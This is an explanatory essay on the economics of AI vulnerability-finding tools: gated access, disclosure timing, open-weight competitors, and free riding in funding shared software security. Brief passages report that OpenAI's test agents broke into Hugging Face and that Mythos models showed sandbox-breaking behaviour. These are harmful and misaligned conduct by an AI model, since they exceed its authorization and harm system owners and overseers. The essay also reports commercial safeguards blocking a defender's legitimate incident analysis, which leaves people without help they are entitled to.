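# Should AI tools that find software flaws be priced as a private good or a public good?

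## Background: how software flaws are found and fixed, and who has the strongest AI tools

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm, such as stealing data or taking control of a machine. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. Since April 2026, the best AI models have been able to do much of this work on a large scale. The companies that build these models have limited the strongest versions to users they have vetted. Those users pay according to how much text and code the model reads and writes, unless someone gives them credits, which are an allowance of free use valued at the seller's list price.

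Volunteers and small nonprofits with no security budget maintain much of the software that most needs checking. They give it away, and hospitals, banks and phone networks run it. How AI companies price bug-finding tools therefore affects many people who will never buy them.

### The life of a flaw

wolfSSL is a cryptography library, a package of ready-made code that other programs use to secure their connections. Billions of devices contain it. In early 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, ran a model called Claude Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 widely used free software projects. According to the May 22 update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's program for securing critical software, the model found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit, meaning a working method of using it. The exploit forged certificates, the digital documents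 by which a program checks that a website is what it claims to be. An attacker with a forged certificate could host a fake bank site, and a visitor would see nothing wrong.

Someone then has to establish whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is and what to fix first, which security teams call triage. When Anthropic scans free software, it or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. If they didn't, this work would fall to the project's maintainers, the people who review changes to the code and release new versions, often unpaid. Maintainers were already getting large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports before Mythos arrived.

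Researchers next report the flaw privately to the maintainers and publish it only after a patch or an agreed delay. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and researchers follow it because publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone had a fix. The usual delay, which Anthropic also uses, is 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days from the patch if the patch comes sooner. The period after the patch gives users time to update.

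The maintainers then write the patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. They have to find the cause, fix it without breaking programs that rely on the old behavior, and test the result. Patching the severe flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average. The maintainers then release a new version, usually with a public advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the shared catalog of known vulnerabilities. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194.

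A release protects nobody until somebody installs it. With a library, this can take several steps. For example, a router's maker has to build the corrected wolfSSL into its own software, and then the router's owner has to install the update. Meanwhile the patch is public, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Models of this class also make that comparison cheaper and faster, so Anthropic regards the lag between discovery and installation as a growing danger.

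The process of finding and fixing a flaw is shorter when one rich company controls most of it. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, used its model GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume that the position was within range and skip the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of the program. The model also found a second flaw that helped an attacker break out of the enclosure meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them privately, and Google fixed the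 first as CVE-2026-15903. Google pays the engineers who maintain V8 and runs the system that updates Chrome on users' machines, while a library with two volunteer maintainers has no comparable resources.

### Why so much depends on unpaid work

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change, usually at no charge. Companies build on it because writing their own encryption library or video decoder can take years, and the free one that thousands of others already use is probably better. A commercial product may contain hundreds of open-source components, some of which contain others, and its maker may not have a complete list of them.

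In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), Jim Zemlin calls open source the dominant form of software in businesses and essential to hospitals, banks, telecommunications and transport. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many of the largest open source projects. He has an interest in making this claim, because the foundation is a partner in Anthropic's program and received donations through it. But Anthropic, which sells AI, describes the same dependence. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain the most widely used programs and may lack the money or people to defend them.

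This is not true of every project. Large companies employ many Linux developers, for instance. On other projects, security work tends to fall to people who did not sign up for it. Zemlin writes that maintainers did not start their projects to triage bugs, test patches and plan announcements, and that the best security tools have been a luxury for organizations with large budgets.

The users at the far end are often no richer. In June, Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government are especially exposed (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole 2026). Skilled attackers may once have thought such targets not worth the effort, but automation changes that. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

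### What the strongest models can find

The clearest comparison between an older and a newer model comes from Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, first scanned it with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 as a result. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that one evaluation, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The two scans may not have been equally thorough, but a difference in effort alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

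However, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The gain was in speed and quantity. For pricing, this may matter more than finding bugs that humans can't, because customers can now buy by the scan a skill that used to depend on hiring one of a few experts.

Some of the flaws had gone undetected for many years. The launch announcement for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, video software used in many other programs, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting the flaw. By late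 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

Anthropic reported in May that outside firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The firms judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. This is a very good result for an automated tool, but more than a third of the findings were either false or less severe than the model had rated them.

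Later versions of Mythos are stronger. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the version current in December 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that researchers had already published. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Tests on published flaws are weaker evidence of how well a model finds unknown ones, and the evidence for that comes from users. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures on Firefox, even though a year of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A maintainer who can only get the second-best model will probably miss some flaws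 that an attacker with the best one could find.

Meserole argued that the best models' abilities follow a steady trend and should have surprised nobody: an AI system found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, and by summer 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. If that is right, other developers will reach the same level, including some who do not vet their users. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected this within 6 to 12 months.

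### Who may use them

Gated access means that only users the developer has approved can use a model, whatever the price. Anthropic introduced it for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, saying the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, announced the addition of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many from fields with little presence in the original group, such as power, water and health care.

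Later that month the US government cut off access by imposing export controls on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and on Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. A defender abroad would have lost access overnight even after paying in full. Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable after two weeks. Mythos 5 was at first available again only to a set of US organizations.

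OpenAI's equivalent program is called Daybreak. On August 10 the company divided it into two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which adds models trained for cybersecurity. By September 3 Daybreak had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In the same paper, OpenAI promised to subsidize use by open-source maintainers and other defenders short of money.

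Since August 21, Anthropic has let business customers on its Enterprise plan run Mythos scans through a product called Claude Security. These customers receive findings and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, such as a request for an exploit. On October 6, Anthropic opened three tiers of direct access to applicants and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier.

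The current versions date from November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, but its safeguards pass many security requests to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same list price for both, so approval, rather than price, determines who can use Mythos 5.2. The table shows the position in December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

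| Access | Who can get it | What it gives for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying user | Everyday code review and patching; safeguards block exploit writing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Approved organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Mythos 5.2 for triage, validation of flaws and incident response |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Approved organizations, up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 for exploit development and authorized test attacks |
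| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Approved organizations, up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government | Mythos 5.2 for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models; no specialized cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval |

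Anthropic and OpenAI have quite different rules for lone maintainers. Anthropic accepts individual applications for Mythos 5.2 and aims to answer them within two days. Applicants need a paid plan and a government photo ID. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue, which requires a paid plan and a physical security key. Blue includes none of the specialized models and keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

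### Some terms from economics

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can exclude people who do not pay. A sandwich is a private good because only one person can eat it and the shop can refuse anyone who does not pay. A flood wall is a public good. It protects every house behind it equally well, however many there are, and its builders have no practical way to exclude a household that refused to contribute. A subscription television channel is a club good because viewers can share it without using it up, but the supplier can scramble the signal for people who do not pay. Its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more viewer) is close to zero.

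An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it, such as the losses a bank's customers suffer after a software company skips a security review. Free riding is benefiting from protection that others pay for, as a household does when a flood wall built with its neighbors' money also protects it.

The labels "private good" and "public good" help predict where ordinary selling will supply too little, but they do not settle who should supply a good. Governments buy private goods such as school lunches, and commercial radio stations provide a public good by broadcasting free to anyone with a receiver.

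A volunteer who maintains a library like wolfSSL and is approved to use Mythos 5.2 still has to pay for the plan and the scans, then find free time to triage the results and write the patches. The hospitals and banks that would benefit from this work are not part of the transaction, and some do not know that their systems use the library. This leaves open who should pay to protect software when its maintainers cannot.

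## Which parts of AI bug-finding are private goods and which are public goods

AI companies sell bug-finding as one service, but a library like wolfSSL becomes safer only after somebody gets access to a model, runs a scan, learns of a flaw and publishes a patch, and users install it. The table applies the economists' two tests to each of these steps.

| Part | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can a supplier exclude non-payers? | Kind of good |
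|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Hardly: approving one user does not displace another | Yes, while the developer keeps the model on its own servers | Club good |
| A scan | Yes: it occupies processors | Yes: the seller can stop when the money runs out | Private good |
| An unpublished finding | The knowledge remains, but a secret loses value as it spreads | Yes, until somebody else finds the flaw | Club good; a seller can also offer it to a single buyer |
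| A published patch to open-source code | No | No | Public good |
| An installed update | Yes: it takes staff time and protects particular machines | Usually: a technician can refuse unpaid work | Mostly private, with some benefit to others |

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) similarly argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a suspected flaw, a confirmed one, a working exploit and an accepted fix have different buyers and prices, yet public debate tends to call them all bugs and count them together.

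### From scarce computing to a free patch

A scan uses scarce computing. The model reads part of a program, guesses where it might fail, writes and runs a test, and tries again if the guess was wrong. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use, and a scan that finds nothing can use as many as one that succeeds. Niels Provos, a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe, reported on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, that one search of a medium-sized codebase took about 10 million tokens. While a processor is running that search, it cannot serve anyone else. Companies that sell AI models also run short of computing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it included the model in subscriptions only until June 22 and made any extension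 depend on spare capacity.

Access is different, because approving a second applicant uses some staff time but otherwise takes nothing from the first. The developer can exclude people only while it keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can take the copies back.

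One person can share a finding with another without knowing any less about the flaw. Sharing it makes the flaw less secret, though, and some buyers pay mainly for secrecy. Pesoli and colleagues cite the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, which offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. Those prices are for exclusive exploits that work reliably, which take far more effort than a finding. Even so, they are high compared with the little over $17 million that Google paid in 2025 to all the outside researchers who reported flaws to it. Governments also buy exploits, so some of them would rather certain flaws stayed secret.

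A patch becomes a public good once it is published. After wolfSSL's maintainers released theirs, any router maker or bank could copy it without leaving less for anyone else. The maintainers could not charge the people it protected, because an open-source license lets anyone use the code. Some firms sell early fixes, but only until the public version appears.

Installing updates is mostly a private good. A hospital technician who spends an evening testing and installing an update protects the hospital's own machines and cannot use that evening for anything else. But other people benefit too. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Thomas Mosk (2026) found that the published flaws attackers went on to use in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers gather into large networks of infected devices. An owner who updates such a router also protects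 strangers whom the network might have attacked.

A volunteer who scans wolfSSL is buying a private good, which a company can sell like any other cloud service. If the scan leads to a patch, the patch is a public good that the volunteer cannot charge for, and this is the argument for having someone else pay for the scan.

### What to charge and whom to admit

People often use the word "access" for two separate decisions, how much to charge and whom to let in. Access to Mythos 5.2 is restricted and access to Fable 5.2 is not, yet both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic. In June, Anthropic had also priced Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 the same, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

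Access and price can be combined in other ways. Glasswing members could spend credits, so a scan could be free to them while the program stayed closed to everyone else. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has released the weights of its model Kimi K3, and TechInformed reports that the license lets people use, modify and redistribute it, with extra conditions for some businesses. Most users need no approval and pay no fee, and need only the computing to run it. A government could also pay for every scan run by approved water companies and exclude everyone else.

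Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because people could misuse it to create cyberattacks. That risk is a good reason to check who customers are, but a poor reason to charge them more. A criminal group that expects to earn millions will readily pay a few hundred dollars for a scan, while an unpaid maintainer may not. A price high enough to deter criminals would drive away nearly all the volunteers first. Once an AI developer has approved a maintainer, the risk of misuse by other people has no bearing on how much, if anything, that maintainer should pay.

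An AI developer can also restrict tasks instead of people. In September, Anthropic let users of the generally available Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards still blocked riskier requests that could help attackers as well as defenders. A maintainer without approval can therefore do more than in April, when using Mythos Preview for any task required approval.

### How timing changes the value of a finding

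Defenders gain most from a finding when they have it before attackers do. Mosk goes further and says that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recounts an older, apparently conflicting doubt from Eric Rescorla, who asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea, since a flaw that somebody else would have found anyway is worth less to find. Mosk and Rescorla can both be right, because finding a flaw a week before another defender would have saves only a week, whereas finding it a week before an attacker would have may prevent a break-in.

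Rescorla also worried that removing one flaw from a program with many still leaves attackers plenty of others to use. Cheap scanning probably weakens this objection, because maintainers can now remove hundreds of flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

Pesoli and colleagues cite data from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks attacks, on 884 vulnerabilities whose exploitation was first documented in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day they entered the public catalog.

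Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders. The publisher cannot keep the patch from either attackers or non-payers, and the corrected code shows attackers where the flaw was. People who install updates late may be in more danger the day after a release than the day before. A 2026 article for Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, cites an average gap of less than one day between disclosure and exploitation. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43.

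Both numbers cover only flaws that attackers use, so they don't describe a typical flaw. VulnCheck confirmed that about 1% of the vulnerabilities cataloged in 2025 had been exploited by the end of the year. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, so defenders have to hurry to fix many that would never have hurt them.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these pressures. Until the flaw is made public, the finding is a club good, available only to the finder, the maintainers and whoever is helping them. This relies on no attacker finding the same flaw in that time, which is less likely when many people can run similar scans.

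Glasswing provides the best evidence so far on whether a surge in disclosures leads to a surge in attacks. Mosk compared 13 large US member organizations with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, before and after Glasswing launched in April. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between their changes measures the effect of access. The members' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

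Each month, both before and after the launch, the members disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but largely because the members disclosed more flaws, which suggests that attackers were not using the extra ones. This does not show that the scans prevented attacks, since the number of flaws already under attack when disclosed did not fall either. Because the counts are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The data also do not show when users installed the patches.

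### The dispute over the gate

Some critics accept restricting access to a model but object to how developers handle it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the website Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write that the restriction gives defenders a head start, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using that time to help the defenders most in need. They also list drawbacks of the delay: useful products reach people later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims, and organizations divide into those with the technology and those without.

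Besides access, hospitals, ports and water companies need tools that fit their systems, staff who can supervise those tools, and money. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools suited to them, and fund engineers to work on site. They point to ARPA-H, a US health research agency, which is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Much of this help is a private good in the economist's sense, since an engineer working at one port cannot be at another. Approving a thousand more organizations would therefore cost much less than making the approval useful to them.

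In an article for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast, the US cable and internet company, object to AI companies alone deciding who gets the tools. They argue that no single developer knows all the technology on which energy, finance and communications depend, so private selection will leave gaps. It can also distort competition. For example, JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner while other large banks were not, and customers may care which bank got the better tool.

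Garg and colleagues want public rules that set who is eligible, what members owe in return, the order in which they get access, who coordinates, and what happens to those who misuse the model. They cite coordinated disclosure as a precedent because it replaced years of quarrels between researchers and software companies with shared norms, without a licensing system. Comcast runs networks that would probably qualify under such rules, so the proposal is in its interest, but the argument about gaps holds regardless. The article calls securing critical infrastructure a "public interest function" and notes that early access brings oversight and security costs for developers, but it does not settle who should pay.

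Anthropic's terms also deny access to firms controlled from China and Russia, a restriction Mosk compares to an export control. Huawei and Lenovo sell far beyond China, so the exclusion may leave flaws in equipment that people in other countries use.

Some of the benefit spreads to outsiders. After the launch, independent researchers without Mythos had to compete with the members' AI-assisted teams. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the members' code then reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, but the researchers seem to have moved to software that the model had not reached.

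The main objection to wider access is that it also helps attackers. Each new member organization may have a careless or dishonest employee, and impostors could use published criteria to pass as legitimate applicants. A developer can cut off a customer it catches misusing the tool, but it can't undo what the customer has already learned. The objection is serious and probably justifies keeping some restrictions on access to the most dangerous abilities.

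But restrictions on AI models can also block defenders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Aspen Digital article on the months since Mythos. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. An attacker could have downloaded the same model. The protection that restrictions offer therefore depends on what people can do without the restricted models.

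### What cheaper models can find

Soon after the launch of Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE tested small, cheap models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells a service that works with many models, so it has a reason to play down any one model's lead. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight of them were given the piece of code containing a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and all eight found it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. They did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One model reconstructed the whole problem, while another labeled the code safe.

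A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the fix. Fort reran the test on six models, three times each, and only one never flagged the repaired code. False alarms like these would take a volunteer maintainer many hours to check.

A larger limitation, which Fort acknowledges, is that the testers had already picked out the relevant code. Pesoli and colleagues explain that success on a known flaw is not the same as discovery, because most of the cost lies in failed attempts before the model reaches the right part of a large program. A tester who points to that part has already done that work. AISLE responded with a free scanner that used small models to search whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed.

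Provos also tested the whole search, starting with the OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. He built a harness, software that directs a model, keeps its notes and runs its tests. With this harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced commercial model, identified the flaw, though Provos had chosen the code and had to guide a stronger model by hand to confirm it. After he improved the harness, GLM 5.1, an older open-weight model from Z.ai, found a previously unreported flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. Each search cost about $30 to $150, depending on the model. It still took a stronger model and an expert to judge how serious the new flaw was.

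Restricted models appear to have a smaller advantage in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Mythos Preview. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building a working exploit.

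Open-weight models are further behind, but not by long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. AISI warned that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

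Kimi K3's test results show that "parity" was too strong a word that summer. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in July. It did better than GLM-5.2 but gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. However, it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. Developers cannot reliably prevent such use, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2.

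The case for gating is therefore strongest for exploit development, where the lead is large, but it lasts perhaps several months for each generation of models. It is much weaker for finding flaws in one's own source code. Keeping a good scanner from a maintainer does little to stop an attacker who has a slightly worse one, and small projects have the most to lose. According to *After Cheap Discovery*, Adam Chlipala argues that attackers mostly left obscure code alone because experts' hours were too scarce to spend on it, the same point Meserole made about small operators. That protection may be gone now that a search costs $30.

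As open-weight models catch up, access to a given level of ability stops being a club good, because no developer can exclude anyone from it. Scans remain a private good, because a maintainer still needs processors, or the money to rent them, every time the code changes.

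## Why users of shared software spend too little on its security

The maintainer of a free library may not be able to afford regular scans, but the companies that use the library usually can. They also have more to lose from a break-in. Yet each company may be acting sensibly when it contributes nothing, even if together they would gain many times the cost of the scans.

### Adding up everyone's gains

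A bakery should make another sandwich if one customer values it at more than it costs. A public good serves everybody at once, so the comparison has to include all its users. The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the rule in 1954: keep adding to a public good until the sum of all users' marginal benefits, meaning what each gains from one more unit, equals the marginal cost of that unit. For n users, this is

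MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* apply the rule to Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. They should take a bigger flat as long as the extra space is worth more to the two of them together than it costs.

Suppose 10,000 firms use a library, and $200,000 worth of scans, triage and patches would cut each firm's expected losses by $1,000 a year. (An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) The work would save the firms together $10 million a year, fifty times its cost. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend $200,000 to save $1,000 a year. If all the firms split the bill, each would owe only $20, but each would still do better to let the others pay, because the patches would be free to everyone.

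The maintainers cannot solve this by selling the patches. An extra copy of a patch costs nothing, so any price above zero turns away users who could have benefited at no cost to anyone, but giving patches away brings in no money to pay for the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this is a general difficulty with goods that cost nothing to share, because standard price theory implies a price of zero, and usually nobody supplies them at that price.

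If the users also include a cloud company that would save $300,000 from the same work, that company pays the $200,000 and comes out $100,000 ahead, and the other 10,000 firms get their protection free. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called such a group "privileged". According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Olson*, members of a privileged group would gain more from the good than it would cost them to provide it alone.

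Even a privileged group buys too little security. Suppose each additional $200,000 of work halves the remaining risk. The savings from each round then shrink as follows.

| Each $200,000 of work | Saves the cloud company | Saves each smaller firm | Saves all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $300,000 | $1,000 | $10,300,000 |
| 2nd | $150,000 | $500 | $5,150,000 |
| 3rd | $75,000 | $250 | $2,575,000 |
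| 6th | $9,375 | $31 | $321,875 |
| 7th | $4,688 | $16 | $160,938 |

The cloud company stops after the first round, because the second would cost it $200,000 and save it only $150,000. Under Samuelson's rule, the group should buy six rounds, which would reduce the remaining risk from half of the original level to less than 2%. Even a project with a rich sponsor may therefore get far too little security work.

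### Who pays when several people's efforts matter

In the example, it makes no difference who does the work. Often it does. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modeled a system whose safety depends on the efforts of several people, each of whom decides separately how much to do. User i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives a value of vᵢ if the system keeps working. P is the probability that it does. P rises with F, the combined effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The user's expected payoff is

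P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Varian considered three ways of combining two users' efforts:

- **Total effort**, F = x₁ + x₂. A city wall is as strong as the work that all its builders put into it.
- **Weakest link**, F = min(x₁, x₂). Attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot**, F = max(x₁, x₂). The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

The question in each case is which levels of effort form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user could do better by changing only their own effort.

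With total effort, user 1 keeps adding effort until

v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁

where P′ is the gain in probability from one more unit. The user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, wants the most effort in total. Once that user has supplied it, nobody else gains by adding more, so everyone else contributes nothing. The cloud company in the example is in this position.

The best outcome for both users together would satisfy

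(v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁ + x₂) = c

where c is the lower of the two costs. This is Samuelson's rule again, since it counts both users' gains. It calls for more effort, and sometimes from a different person. A bank may have the most to lose from a flaw in a library, for instance, while the library's own maintainers could fix it for a tenth of what the bank would spend. Left alone, the bank may pay for its own engineers when it would be cheaper to pay the maintainers. The shortfall also grows with the number of users. If all users are identical, the equilibrium effort stays the same however many there are, while the ideal effort keeps rising.

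In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful user, so everyone matches that user's effort. The shared level can be anywhere from zero to the most that the user with the lowest v/c is willing to do. Varian expects users to settle at the top of this range, since all of them prefer it. If the users are identical, this is also the best outcome for the group, and nobody underspends. But when users differ, Varian finds that adding more of them makes weakest-link systems less reliable, because each newcomer may be the one who cares least or finds precautions hardest. Systems that depend on total effort become more reliable as such a group grows.

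In the best-shot case, where only the largest effort counts, two users with similar ratios of benefit to cost each have a reason to wait for the other, because either could end up paying. Suppose the user with slightly less to gain has already paid for good protection. The other would like a little more, but cannot add to that effort and would have to start from nothing, so free riding is the better choice. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the highest-ratio user paying for everything, which is too strong when the ratios are similar.

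Waiting can also be a deliberate tactic. If users choose in turn and security depends on the sum of their efforts, a company that visibly refuses to pay may leave the cost to another company that values security somewhat less and will buy somewhat less of it. In Varian's model, choosing in turn never produces more security than choosing simultaneously, and sometimes produces less.

Varian also sketches a contest in which the chance of a break-in depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If they are higher, the defender has to try as hard as possible and still faces attacks. The sketch is rough, because with the diminishing returns that Varian assumes elsewhere, an attacker would do best to try as hard as possible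 or not at all. But it suggests another harm from free riding, which is that a defender who counts only its own losses has less at stake than all the users together, and so may lose a contest that they could have won jointly.

### Finding, repairing and installing

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, apply Varian's cases to software development. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, so writing correct code can depend on the weakest link. Testing may depend on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

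Searching for flaws with AI fits the total-effort case only loosely. Two scans by the same model will find many of the same flaws, so the second adds less than the first. When only the strongest model can find a particular flaw, the search is closer to best shot, and scans by weaker models add nothing. Users may then spend too little in total and still waste money on duplicate scans. If fifty banks each scan the same library in private, they pay for fifty scans but may learn little more than they would have from one or two.

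Writing a patch is nearly a pure best-shot problem, since one correct patch serves everybody and a second is useless. But this holds only for a single flaw. An attacker needs just one way in, so a product built from hundreds of open-source components may be only as safe as the worst of them. A router maker that pays for repairs to wolfSSL gains less if attackers can use a neglected image decoder in the same router. It therefore has less reason to pay for any one component unless somebody looks after the others.

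Installing updates resembles the weakest-link case when machines share a network, because an attacker who gets in through one outdated machine can often reach the rest. The resemblance fails for unconnected machines, since a clinic in Ohio that installs a patch closes that hole whatever a bank in Osaka does. When attackers use many infected routers to flood a website with traffic, the harm depends on how many owners failed to update, which is closer to the total-effort case.

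### When other people's carelessness makes precautions less worthwhile

Free riders spend less because others have already spent enough, but a firm on a shared network may also spend less because others have spent nothing. Kunreuther and Heal developed the second idea in *Interdependent Security* (2002), using the example of an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening catches a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from another airline. The bag carrying the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta and was not inspected in Frankfurt or London.

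In one numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 because of its own bags. A partner airline that doesn't screen adds a 10% chance of the same loss. Screening costs $185.

| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | $185 | $285 |
| **Airline does not screen** | $200 | $280 |

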